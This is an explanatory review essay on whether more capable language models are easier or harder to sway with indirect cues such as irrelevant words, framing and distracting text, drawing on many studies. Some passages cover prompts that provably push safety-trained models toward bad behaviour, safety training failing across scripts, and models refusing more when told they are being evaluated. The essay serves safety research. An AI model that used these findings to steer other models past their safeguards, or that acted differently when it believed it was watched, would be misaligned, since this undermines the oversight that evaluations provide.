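# Does Better Abstraction Make AI Models Easier to Steer with Indirect Cues?

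## What indirect cues are and how their effect is measured

A language model is a computer program that continues text, and irrelevant words in its input can affect what it writes. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, gave OpenAI's model GPT-4o the words "He likes yellow. He works as a", and it continued with "school bus driver". The prompt didn't ask for a job related to yellow, and a man's favorite color is very weak evidence about his job. An indirect cue is a part of the input that shifts the model's behavior by suggesting an idea, without instructing the model or giving it a reason. Models have since become much more capable, meaning they do better on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. There are serious arguments both that this makes them easier to steer with indirect cues and that it makes them harder to steer.

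### What counts as a cue

Instructions are the easiest to distinguish from indirect cues. "Name a job that involves the color yellow" might also lead a model to answer "bus driver", but then the model would be doing what the user asked.

It is harder to rule out that the model treats the cue as evidence. Liking yellow might be a faint clue to a man's character, and hence to his work, so the model could be guessing sensibly. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested this by giving the preference to a different person, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". Henry's liking for koalas is no evidence of what Michael eats, yet the answers of all nine models still leaned toward the concept. Four of the nine leaned further than when both sentences were about the same person. This is strong evidence against the sensible-guess explanation, at least for short prompts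 like these.

Other cues are closer to real evidence. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, define a cue as added text that points to one answer without real evidence for it. One of their examples is a user who writes "I think the answer is B." If the user happens to know the subject, that sentence is some evidence. The experiment makes B wrong, so errors are easy to count, but a model that defers to the user is behaving less strangely than one that concludes that a person who likes yellow drives a bus.

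In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put several kinds of text before a single question and recorded how each changed a model's score for "Berlin" as the next word.

| Text placed before "The capital of Germany is" | Kind of text | Change in the score for "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | Evidence | +4.8 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | False claim | −2.6 |
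| "The capital of France is Paris." | Related fact | +1.8 |
| "Computers are useful." | Irrelevant statement | −1.1 |
| "Calculator." | Random word | −0.2 |

A change of −1.1 in the score of "Berlin" cuts its odds to about a third against any word whose score stays the same. The false claim gives the model a reason, though a bad one, to answer differently, and the sentence about France shows it what sort of answer fits. The sentence about computers does neither, but the score of "Berlin" still falls.

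The random word also moves the score slightly, and larger amounts of nonsense have a larger effect. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found that long runs of made-up words built from random letters changed leading models' answers to some exam questions. The yellow example differs from this kind of noise because the meaning of the cue predicts the direction of the shift. For instance, "He likes green" gave "landscape architect". Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026), in *Model Hypnosis*, define cues more broadly, as choices of content or wording that neither tell the model which answer to give nor supply evidence about the question. These include typos, which don't suggest any idea that would be easy to name. They found the effect in both small and large models. The line between a cue and noise is therefore blurry, so an experiment has to measure the effect of noise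 instead of assuming there is none.

Irrelevant concepts, like the color yellow, are only one kind of cue. Metaphors and analogies can bring in associations that the writer never intended. Even an idiom can do this. When GPT-4o was told that a woman "got cold feet" before speaking and stayed home the next day because she had hurt a part of her body, it filled in "ankle". Wording can also affect a response when the facts stay the same, which psychologists call a framing effect. An input can also hint at who is asking or what the situation is. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a note that said the conversation was a scored safety evaluation, but did not ask for refusals, raised refusals of harmful requests by an average of 13.8 percentage points across four models and six languages.

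### How a model comes to respond to cues

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The scores can depend on every earlier word, including "yellow". No separate step removes irrelevant words, so the network has to learn how much each word should count.

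Most of that learning happens in pre-training, when a model acquires its general capabilities by predicting next or missing words across billions or trillions of examples (*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, 2026). The Qwen Team pre-trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). Text on that scale mentions yellow school buses many times. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text but has had little practice as an assistant. In post-training, developers train the model on smaller sets of examples and reward good answers, so that it follows instructions and keeps to rules. Different developers sometimes carry out different stages (*International AI Safety Report 2026*), so two quite different assistants can share one base model.

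Abstraction lets training on one sentence help with another. A network turns each word into a long list of numbers, and it abstracts to the extent that those numbers capture what different words, languages or situations have in common. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. When researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model.

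Abstraction can also be measured. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) takes 80 pairs, each a common word and its translation, and tests whether the direction from word to translation inside the network is the same for every pair. Identical directions would score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. In the final layer of Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, the average over 18 such relations was 0.207, so the relation is partly shared and partly specific to each pair. This score describes how a network represents a relation, but not whether the network will use it at the right moment.

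### Noticing an idea and judging whether it matters

A model uses two abilities when it processes a cue. Recognition detects the idea that the cue suggests, and relevance judgment determines whether that idea should affect the answer.

The Stroop test measures how well people can disregard a word that is easy to read. It asks them to name the color in which a word appears when the word itself may spell a different color, such as "red" in blue ink. *CogBattery* (2026) reports that in a text version of the test, people's accuracy fell from 97.6% when word and color agreed to 92.5% when they clashed. The accuracy of language models fell from 92.6% to 55.5%, and they answered with the word itself in 37.6% of the clashing trials. The gap between models and people was much smaller for models with at least 27 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), but only nine models were that large.

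A model may correctly judge relevance when asked and still fail to apply that judgment. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) showed models a passage of reasoning that solved a different question and asked whether it addressed the one at hand. Most models answered well, and larger ones answered better. But when the researchers inserted the same passages into the models' own reasoning, the models tended to continue along the irrelevant line. Relevance judgment therefore has to be measured by what a model does with a task, rather than by its answers to direct questions about relevance.

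Conversely, a cue can register inside the network but have little effect on behavior. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of 35 models to tell test settings from ordinary use. The best classifier scored 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the two settings were easy to separate even inside models whose behavior was near chance. Telling a model to disregard an idea also works only partly. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), models told to avoid a concept largely stopped mentioning it, but their text stayed closer in meaning to the concept than text from prompts that had never mentioned it.

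Much of the dispute about capable models is over which improves faster, their ability to recognize cues or their ability to avoid wrongly acting on them. Suppose a small model recognizes 40% of cues and wrongly acts on half of those, so cues sway it 20% of the time. A larger model recognizes 90% and wrongly acts on 30% of those, so cues sway it 27% of the time, even though it is better at both tasks. A still larger model recognizes 98% and wrongly acts on 10% of those, so cues sway it about 10% of the time. Susceptibility could thus rise with capability and then fall, and a study that covers only part of the range would find a trend in one direction.

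### Measuring the shift

Susceptibility is how far behavior changes between an input with the cue and a matched input without it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model gives answer X in 30 of 100 runs of the control prompt and in 45 of 100 runs of the cued prompt:

susceptibility = 45% − 30% = 15 percentage points

The 45% alone doesn't show the cue's effect, because the model already favored X fairly often without the cue. Repeated runs are necessary because a model usually picks its tokens partly at random. With 100 runs per condition, the 15-point shift has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points either way, which 1,000 runs per condition would reduce to about 4.

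Chen and colleagues ran a real test of the same form, asking models to guess the gender of a person who had walked past something stereotypically feminine, such as a flower shop. In the control condition, the person was walking down the street. The share of female answers rose from 14.2% in the control condition to 34.8% with the cue, a shift of 20.6 percentage points. Gupta and colleagues instead measure the probability that the model assigns to the cued answer, which also detects shifts too small to change the final choice.

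Measuring a cue's effect depends on how well the control prompt matches the cued prompt. Ideally, the control has the same length and form and lacks only the cued idea, but few controls meet this standard. Chen and colleagues found that gender-neutral concepts also shifted models slightly toward female words. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) attributes wrong answers to various sources, but its prompts use "guessed" for the student and "chose" for the other sources, so a weaker response to the student may be due to the verb. Testing several matched paraphrases of each cue would settle this. The study also includes a prompt with neutral filler text, but small effects are hard to interpret without a count of how often filler alone moves a model to the same wrong answer.

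A small average change in accuracy can hide large changes on individual questions. When Zhang and colleagues put their made-up words before questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell by only 2.1 points. Some questions became easier for the model and others harder, and the changes largely canceled out. On the worst-affected tenth of questions, accuracy fell by 26.2 points after a correction for chance. The researchers made this correction because both the loss in the worst tenth and the size of change regardless of direction would be above zero by chance even if the added text did nothing. They estimated how large each would be in that case and subtracted it.

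### Why model sizes are hard to compare

A weak model can look robust because it misses the cue rather than because it has better judgment. Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, told models that a house was painted some color and had them complete "She saw a". The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, continued with "tree in the yard" whether the house was charcoal black, emerald green, chestnut brown or coral orange. A model with 7 billion parameters continued with "ghostly figure" for the black house and "squirrel on the roof" for the brown one.

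Low scores can also make a model look less susceptible to cues than it is. GPT-4.1's score barely changed when irrelevant text was added to a very hard test, Humanity's Last Exam, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the score had little room to fall, since the model answered only 3.8% of the questions correctly to begin with. The format of a test can cause the same problem. Four of the six base models that Gupta and colleagues studied could hardly answer questions laid out as a chat, which left few correct answers for a cue to change. In that format, post-training seemed to make four models more susceptible. In plain text, which base models can handle, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four.

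Scale, meaning a model's parameter count or the computation used to train it, is an imperfect measure of capability. The Qwen Team reports that its Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters perform about as well as the previous generation's models with 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion, respectively. A chart of susceptibility against parameter count would therefore place similarly capable models far apart.

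Models of different sizes often differ in training too, even within one family. Developers commonly train the smaller ones by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) finds this to be the standard approach in recent reports on the DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Magistral families, so comparing their small and large models partly compares training methods. Meta's own assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B and another called Tulu-3 start from the same base model, so size cannot explain why Gupta and colleagues measured susceptibility 15 to 16 points lower in Meta's.

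Low susceptibility can also be a drawback. Smilga notes that the small models that leaked less also wrote text that was less varied and less responsive to context. Kukreja and colleagues found the same trade-off inside the network when they replaced the output of a block of middle layers with what those layers produce without the extra text. This restored 41% to 90% of the score that the right answer had lost to irrelevant text, but it also removed 45% to 87% of the gain from text that stated the answer. A narrower change worked better. Blocking about ten attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, from reading the added text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy across four tasks and kept most of the benefit of helpful text. Ignoring irrelevant text and using relevant text are therefore at least partly separate skills, so a test with only irrelevant cues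 cannot distinguish a model that filters out irrelevant text from one that responds little to any added text.

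## The case that better understanding gives cues more power

"He likes yellow" can lead a model to "school bus driver" only if the model has learned that school buses are yellow. Each association a model learns therefore lets more inputs influence its output. Abstraction adds still more inputs, because a model can respond to "yellow", the Chinese word for it, and a description of ripe lemons if it represents the color the same way in all three cases.

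Cues can have more power over a more capable model even if its judgment is better, because the gain in recognition can outweigh the gain in judgment. This argument covers only cues whose meaning predicts which way the model's answer will shift, not noise such as made-up words. It holds only if larger models represent ideas more abstractly and if recognizing an idea more clearly gives it more weight in the answer.

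### Are larger models more abstract?

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more features between languages than a smaller model does. A feature is a pattern of activity inside the network that often corresponds to one idea. They recorded which features became active in paragraphs on many topics and in their French and Chinese translations. For each pair of versions, they divided the number of features active in both by the number active in either, and did the same for unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. Overlap was greatest in the middle layers. Haiku's lead over the smaller model was especially clear between Chinese and either English or French, which use a different script.

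These shared features also affect what the model writes. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for "opposite" and inserted features for "synonym" that they had found with an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the prompt's language, although the inserted features had to be several times stronger than normal. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, found similar shared features in models they trained themselves. There is less evidence on model size, since Lindsey and colleagues compared only two models.

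*One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) covers a wider range of sizes, with five of Google's Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and the two versions of a sentence have no tokens in common. The overlap in features between the two versions rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest. Between a sentence in one script and a paraphrase in the other, the overlap stayed at 0.47 to 0.49, while between unrelated sentences it fell from about 0.42 to 0.21. The gap between paraphrases and unrelated sentences therefore grew from about 0.06 to about 0.27. The test used only 30 sets of sentences. Karne suggests that larger models also become more sensitive to exact word choice. If so, cues based on wording would have another way to affect them.

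Other evidence is mixed. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) found that features for toxic text overlapped across languages somewhat more in an 8-billion-parameter model than in a 1.7-billion-parameter one. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) found that newer generations of models tend to process languages in a more unified way, but newer models also differ in their training. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), however, found that when text was converted from its usual script into Latin letters, larger models understood it fairly well, but it still activated few of the same language-related units as the original. This suggests that models can become more capable without their representations merging.

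Training data may explain some of the disagreement. Serbian is common in both scripts, so a model is trained on the same ideas in each, which is less true of many languages. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) argues that a model represents languages separately when the language of a text is easy to detect and helps to predict the answer. More data can also produce abstraction without a larger network. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found that shared detectors replaced those for individual languages during the pre-training of BLOOM, a multilingual model. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) trained models on one language each, and their representations grew more alike as the training text increased from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. On balance, larger models seem to be more abstract, but much of the evidence concerns translation, which is a narrower skill than connecting a favorite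 color with a job.

The effect of scale may also depend on the subject. In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) compared Meta's Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on problems in law, code, science and math. One measure counts the dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the network's internal state across problems. Another, alignment, measures how consistent the direction of the state's movement is from the start of an answer to its end, and equals 1 if the direction is the same every time.

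| Subject | Dimensions, 8 billion parameters | Dimensions, 70 billion parameters | Change in alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 501 | 274 | +0.22 |
| Code | 115 | 92 | +0.18 |
| Science | 237 | 235 | +0.15 |
| Math | 501 | 501 | −0.01 |

Anderson concludes that scale reorganizes legal reasoning, sorts code into distinct strategies and leaves science and math essentially unchanged. "Essentially unchanged" doesn't fit science well, because its alignment clearly rose (95% interval 0.08 to 0.22). The math result is doubtful because law in the small model and math in both models have exactly the same dimension count (501) and the same ratio of that count to a local version of it (9.82). Different datasets and models are unlikely to match so closely by chance. A cap in the calculation could produce the match, and would also hide any real change in math.

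The study also counts dimensions in the network's state at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. A drop in the count could mean that the larger model represents what legal cases have in common, or only that it discards differences between them. The study is a reason to test cues in several subjects, but weak evidence that larger models are more abstract.

### Cues as evidence about a hidden concept

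Even if a larger model recognizes more ideas, some mechanism has to connect that recognition to its answer. One account comes from research on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its parameters. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 gave "Polish" as the most likely continuation of "Marie Curie was", although the prompt never identified nationality as the task. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) explained this as inference about a hidden concept. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, a 2023 survey, credits them with the first such explanation.

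They assume that a hidden concept lies behind each training document. One such concept might be a style of biography that gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. Predicting the next word well requires working out the concept from the text so far, and the model does the same with a prompt:

P(answer | prompt) = sum over concepts of P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

The model's prediction is thus an average of what each concept would predict, weighted by how probable the prompt makes that concept. The weights follow Bayes' rule, so each new piece of text multiplies a concept's odds by how many times more probable that text is under the concept than under the alternatives. The same calculation applies to an instruction and to a passing mention of yellow, and it has no term that distinguishes a reason from a detail.

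The size of the factor depends on how well the model knows the concept. As an illustration, suppose that a concept starts at a probability of 1%, which is odds of 1 to 99, and that five independent cues for it arrive. A model with a vague grasp of the concept multiplies the odds by 1.2 for each cue, and a model with a detailed grasp multiplies them by 3:

- Vague grasp: 1.2⁵ × 1/99 ≈ 0.025, a probability of about 2.5%
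- Detailed grasp: 3⁵ × 1/99 ≈ 2.45, a probability of about 71%

With the factor of 3, five successive cues raise the probability to about 3%, 8%, 21%, 45% and 71%. An experiment with only one cue would barely detect an effect that becomes large with five. The calculation assumes the cues are independent, so it doesn't apply to five synonyms for yellow, which carry little more information than one. It also leaves out the model's judgment of whether a cue is relevant, which could keep each factor close to 1 however well the model recognizes the cue.

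Xie and colleagues tested their account on small networks trained on artificial text from five concepts. With the smallest vocabulary, accuracy rose from 60% with 4 layers to 81% with 12 and 85% with 16. The two larger networks were equally good at predicting ordinary text, so the researchers suggested that size helps a network infer concepts in some way beyond improving its predictions. But the margins of error for those two networks, about 7 and 3 points, are too wide to rule out chance as the cause of the 4-point gain. A different type of network, with a quarter as many parameters as the largest one, scored 96%, so a network's design can matter more than its size. The clearest support for the argument is that a network could not learn from examples of concepts that were missing from its training.

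Real models follow Bayes' rule only roughly. The order of independent pieces of evidence shouldn't matter, but when Xie and colleagues rearranged the same four examples, accuracy varied by 10 to 40 points. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes other research in which language models failed a mathematical test that Bayesian learners must pass. The test is, roughly, that a learner's predictions should not drift on average when it extends a series with its own guesses. The multiplication above is therefore a better guide to how cues can build up than to how far a particular model will move.

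### Why a larger network might let more through

In *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They analyze a very simple network that learns to predict numbers from examples. Its inputs vary a lot in some directions and little in others, and the network's size, r, is the number of directions it can use. They prove that the best network of size r uses the r directions with the most variation and ignores the rest.

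Suppose the inputs vary in ten directions. A disturbance in the seventh direction changes the answer of a network of size ten but not that of a network of size three. The optimal larger network even gives more weight, per unit of input, to a weak direction than to a strong one. The small network is robust because it cannot use the information, just as a model that has never learned about school buses is robust to "yellow".

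Shi and colleagues also report that experiments with Llama models fit their analysis. But the disturbances in their theory are random errors in the inputs and labels, which, unlike indirect cues, don't suggest an idea. Their simple network also can't use context to ignore a direction when it is irrelevant, which a full language model might learn to do. The proof shows that extra capacity can make a model easier to distract, but not that it must do so in a real model.

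### A theorem about prompts and unwanted behavior

The most formal version of the argument concerns harmful behavior. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. The motivation for this split is that training text comes from many sources, some toxic and some polite, which one can sort into two groups. A prompt changes the weights by Bayes' rule, so text that is more probable under P₋ than under P₊ raises the weight of P₋.

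Distinguishability, written β, describes how fast this happens. When P₋ adds a sentence to a passage it has produced, that sentence has one probability under P₋ and another under P₊. P₋ is β-distinguishable from P₊ if the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second averages more than β, however long the passage already is. Each sentence then multiplies the odds of P₋ by a typical factor of at least e^β. The factors of 1.2 and 3 in the illustration correspond to β of about 0.18 and 1.1.

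Wolf and colleagues score behavior from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and assume that P₋ averages no better than some negative score γ after any prompt. They prove that a prompt then exists that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, where ε can be as small as one likes. Its length in sentences is

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

With α at 1% and ε at 0.1, this is about 46 sentences for the factor of 1.2 and 8 for the factor of 3. More distinguishable behaviors need shorter prompts because each sentence gives more evidence for P₋. If training makes the behavior a hundred times rarer, cutting α to 0.01%, the 8 sentences become only 12. Wolf and colleagues also prove that protective instructions at the start of the prompt raise the length that guarantees success, roughly in proportion to their own length. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies have a similar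 effect.

They tested the idea on Meta's Llama 2 13B chat model. Nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, so they trained a copy to behave badly and used its text as the prompt. From how the chat model's output converged on the copy's, they estimated that about three sentences should be enough, which was close to what they observed. They also estimated that β was five times larger in the chat model than in the base model. They conjecture from this that safety training may make bad behavior rarer but also easier to single out.

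The theorem has no term for a model's size or capability. Applying it here requires assuming that more capable models have a higher β because they draw finer distinctions. That is plausible, but the fivefold difference is between stages of training, not model sizes. The prompts in the experiment also displayed the unwanted behavior openly, so the result shows how context can accumulate, but not that subtle hints are enough.

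Some of the assumptions may also fail in real models. Anyone can split a probability distribution into two parts, but the theorem requires one part that behaves badly after every possible prompt and never comes to resemble the other as the text gets longer. A real model may have no such part. The theorem also treats the prompt as text that P₋ or P₊ might have generated. If developers train a chat model on conversations in which users are offensive and the assistant stays polite, offensive user text becomes normal under P₊ too, so it does little to raise the odds of P₋. Such training could lower β for exactly the prompts that matter, and the guarantee would then require a longer prompt or no longer hold.

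### When capability reaches further than safety training

A related hypothesis is that a model's capabilities generalize further than its safety training. Safety training uses far fewer examples than pre-training, so the restraint it teaches may apply to a narrower range of inputs. A model could then understand a cue in a rare script or an unusual metaphor without applying that restraint. The gap could widen as models learn to understand more such inputs.

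Abstraction could also narrow the gap. If developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests in English, and the refusal depends on a feature for harm that all languages share, the model should also refuse in Chinese without any refusal training in Chinese. The hypothesis therefore also requires that safety training depend on less general features than understanding does.

There is some evidence for each possibility. The toxicity features in *Qwen-Scope* overlapped enough for detection to carry over between languages, but the overlap was much weaker between distant languages than related ones. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, which studied text converted into Latin letters, comes closest to showing a gap, since understanding carried over while the internal representations stayed separate. The paper offers this as a possible explanation for earlier observations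 that changing the language or script can alter a model's responses on safety matters, but it doesn't test the explanation directly. A direct test would have to measure both understanding and refusal on the same disguised requests.

### What this view predicts

If better recognition gives cues more power, the increase should be greatest for cues that small models fail to recognize. Even fairly small models may have learned that school buses are yellow, so more capability might add little to that cue's effect. A cue that depends on an obscure fact should affect only models that have learned it. An experiment can check this by testing each model for the association separately, then comparing the results with how much the cue affects that model. The effect of meaningless text should not rise with capability in the same way.

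Cues should also cross languages more easily in larger models, with larger gains between languages that don't share an alphabet. As models grow, a preference stated in Chinese should gain more influence over an English answer than one stated in French. Several weak, independent cues should also combine, each adding a similar amount to the log-odds, and that amount should be larger in more capable models.

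The most informative comparison is between models that were trained as similarly as possible but differ in capability. If the more capable model recognizes a cue more reliably but its answers shift less, recognition does not limit the cue's power, and this view is wrong about that cue.

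## The case that better understanding helps models ignore cues

A capable model knows that school buses are yellow, but it has also learned what leads people into driving, nursing or law, and favorite colors have almost nothing to do with it. The knowledge that lets a model recognize a cue can therefore also help it recognize that the cue is irrelevant.

Pre-training rewards models for discounting uninformative details. If a model predicted "school bus driver" whenever a text said that someone liked yellow, it would usually be wrong, and training would reduce the weight it gives to the color. In the Bayesian account, a detail that is equally probable under every concept leaves the odds unchanged, so a model that has learned these probabilities accurately needs no separate rule for ignoring it.

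But writers rarely mention things at random. If a story opens with a man who likes yellow, a yellow bus is a little more likely to appear later. A model that gives the color some weight may predict text well but answer a user's question badly. Better prediction removes only the weight that comes from error, so the model would still give the color whatever weight reflects how people write.

Post-training may be able to remove some of the rest, and abstraction could help that training generalize more broadly. Suppose developers train a model on math problems that each contain a stray sentence about the weather. A model that represents little beyond the words might learn only to skip sentences about weather, while one that represents those sentences as irrelevant to the question could also skip a remark about koalas, or one in Chinese.

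Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tried training of this sort by rewarding models for picking out the helpful information in prompts that also contained distracting text. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average score on 11 tests rose from 34.8 to 40.8 when the prompt included an unrelated chat history, and from 24.6 to 33.4 when it included misleading text written to resemble the question. Rewarding only correct final answers raised the two scores to 39.2 and 31.5, so most of the gain came from ordinary practice on noisy prompts. The training used different source texts from the tests but the same kinds of distraction, so the results are weak evidence that the improvement carries over to unfamiliar kinds.

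Their comparisons between untrained models gave mixed results. Two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, scored almost the same on clean prompts (58.4 and 58.8), but unrelated documents lowered the smaller one's score by 22.6% and the larger one's by 15.2%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash on clean prompts (77.8 to 70.6) but lost a slightly larger share of its score with every kind of distraction.

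### Adding relevance to the Bayesian example

In the earlier illustration, a model with a detailed grasp of a concept multiplied its odds by 3 for each cue. That model treated every cue as relevant. Suppose instead that it gives each cue a probability r of being relevant. A relevant cue multiplies the odds by L, and an incidental one multiplies them by 1. If the cue is equally common under the alternative concepts in both cases, the effective multiplier is the average:

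rL + (1 − r)

With L = 3 and r = 0.1, the multiplier is 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2, the same as for the model with only a vague grasp. Five cues then raise the concept's probability from 1% to about 2.5%, compared with 71% when the model treats every cue as relevant. At r = 0.5 the multiplier is 2, and five cues raise the probability to about 24%.

A cue's pull depends on how far the multiplier exceeds 1, which is r(L − 1). If better recognition raises L from 3 to 9, then r has to fall from 0.1 to 0.025 to keep the pull the same. Judgment therefore improves faster than recognition if r falls faster than L − 1 grows. r also needs to fall only for incidental cues, because a model that applied r = 0.1 to everything would multiply its odds by only 1.2 for a genuine clue that warranted a factor of 3.

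The calculation assumes that the cues are independent and that the relevance of one reveals nothing about the relevance of the others. The second assumption is doubtful when someone has planted the cues on purpose. If the five cues are either all relevant or all incidental, their combined multiplier is

0.1 × 3⁵ + 0.9 = 25.2

and the probability rises to about 20%. A model that reasons this way would almost ignore one hint but respond strongly to five that point the same way.

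Real networks may not have a single r, because they can filter out irrelevant text in one place and let it interfere in another. Kukreja and colleagues found that the middle-layer attention heads that pick out possible answers give little attention to unrelated text such as "Computers are useful." The right answer still lost support. Other heads shifted part of their attention from the question to the added sentence, and what they contributed from the question became weaker. None of the five models tested had more than about 8 billion parameters, so larger ones might filter more consistently.

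### A theorem that favors larger models

In *Bigger Is Safer*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) argue mathematically that capacity protects a model. They analyze a one-layer network that learns from examples in its prompt. Each task has d hidden weights, and each example pairs d input numbers with their weighted sum plus a random error. The trained network estimates the weights from N examples and uses them to predict the answer for a new input.

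The theorem concerns changes to the tasks, not to the wording of a prompt. An adversary may replace the usual mix of tasks with any mix within a distance ρ, which is roughly how far the weights must move to turn one mix into the other. The worst average error the adversary can cause is then at most

normal error + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + a small remainder

Here C₁ and C₂ are constants, and m is the size of each attention head, meaning the length of the lists of numbers it works with. The safe radius is the largest ρ that keeps the error from rising more than a chosen amount above normal. Zhang, Zhang and Liu conclude that this radius grows at least in proportion to √m, so a head four times as large can withstand twice the disturbance.

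The formula supports that growth only up to a point, because its ρ² term doesn't contain m. For a fixed number of examples, the guaranteed radius eventually levels off. A more basic problem is that the factor √(d/m) comes from a separate assumption about how sensitivity scales with capacity. The formula for how strongly the network's predictions respond to a change in the weights depends on the number of examples and the noise, but not on m. The researchers checked their main derivations in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs, but that can't establish whether real models satisfy the assumption.

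Shi and colleagues studied a similar network and reached the opposite conclusion, because a larger network let in more random error. The extra error shrinks as the prompt gains examples, and useful information in the extra directions that the larger network uses can outweigh it. The two results are compatible because the two studies define size differently and disturb different things, though neither disturbance resembles a passing mention of yellow.

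### What flipped labels can test

Zhang, Zhang and Liu also tested 21 real models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. The models had to classify text as safe or unsafe after seeing a few labeled examples, some with the wrong label. In this experiment, the "safe radius" is the largest share of wrong labels at which a model still classifies more than 70% of new texts correctly. The table shows the results when models saw four examples, and includes only the models that could do the task when all the labels were right.

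| Family | Parameters | Accuracy with correct labels | Safe radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 0.5 billion | 84% | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 1.5 billion | 97% | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 3 billion | 100% | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 7 billion | 98% | 0.57 |
| Cerebras-GPT | 111 million | 74% | 0.13 |
| Cerebras-GPT | 256 million | 85% | 0.27 |
| Cerebras-GPT | 590 million | 92% | 0.30 |
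| Cerebras-GPT | 1.3 billion | 88% | 0.20 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 96% | 0.31 |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 71% | 0.22 |

In all three families, the largest model did worse than the next largest. The researchers note that the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model has more layers than the 7-billion one (36 versus 28) and suggest that depth adds capacity. But the largest Cerebras model has twice as many layers as the one that outperformed it.

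Across all 21 models, the safe radius correlated strongly (0.90) with accuracy on correct labels. Part of this correlation is built into the measure, since a model that starts below 70% accuracy has almost no room for a safe radius. The experiment is fairly good evidence that a model has to be able to do a task before it can do it robustly, but much weaker evidence that size itself makes a model safer.

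Zhang, Zhang and Liu also acknowledge that wrong labels are only a loose test of the theorem. The theorem covers tasks that shift by a measured distance, whereas this experiment corrupts the examples and leaves the task unchanged.

Labels differ even more from conceptual cues, because they are evidence of what the user wants. If a prompt consistently marks good reviews as "negative", a sensible reader concludes that the user wants the labels reversed. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, found that larger models were better at drawing this conclusion. When they flipped every label in the examples, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 against the original labels fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while that of small models barely changed. The large model looks less robust by this measure because it learned more from the examples.

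This result is compatible with a larger safe radius. A good learner can work out the original rule from the majority of labels if fewer than half are wrong, but once more than half are wrong, most labels fit the opposite rule. A model that learned only from the examples should therefore have a safe radius of at most about 0.5. The values of 0.57 and 0.60 suggest that the two largest Qwen models relied partly on what they already knew about safe and unsafe text, but these values are hard to interpret because the researchers describe flipping no more than half of the labels.

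*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) separates these two influences in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Each prompt appeared once with meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food", and once with the labels swapped. Half the sum of the model's two preferences measures how far it follows the examples, and half the difference measures how far it follows the meanings of the words. The two influences were about equally strong, at 2.7 to 2.9 for the examples and 2.2 to 2.7 for the meanings on a logarithmic scale, so the models had almost no preference when the labels were swapped. Resistance to flipped labels can come from stronger prior knowledge or from weaker learning from the examples, and neither is the same as judging that a cue is irrelevant.

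### Spelling, wording and negation

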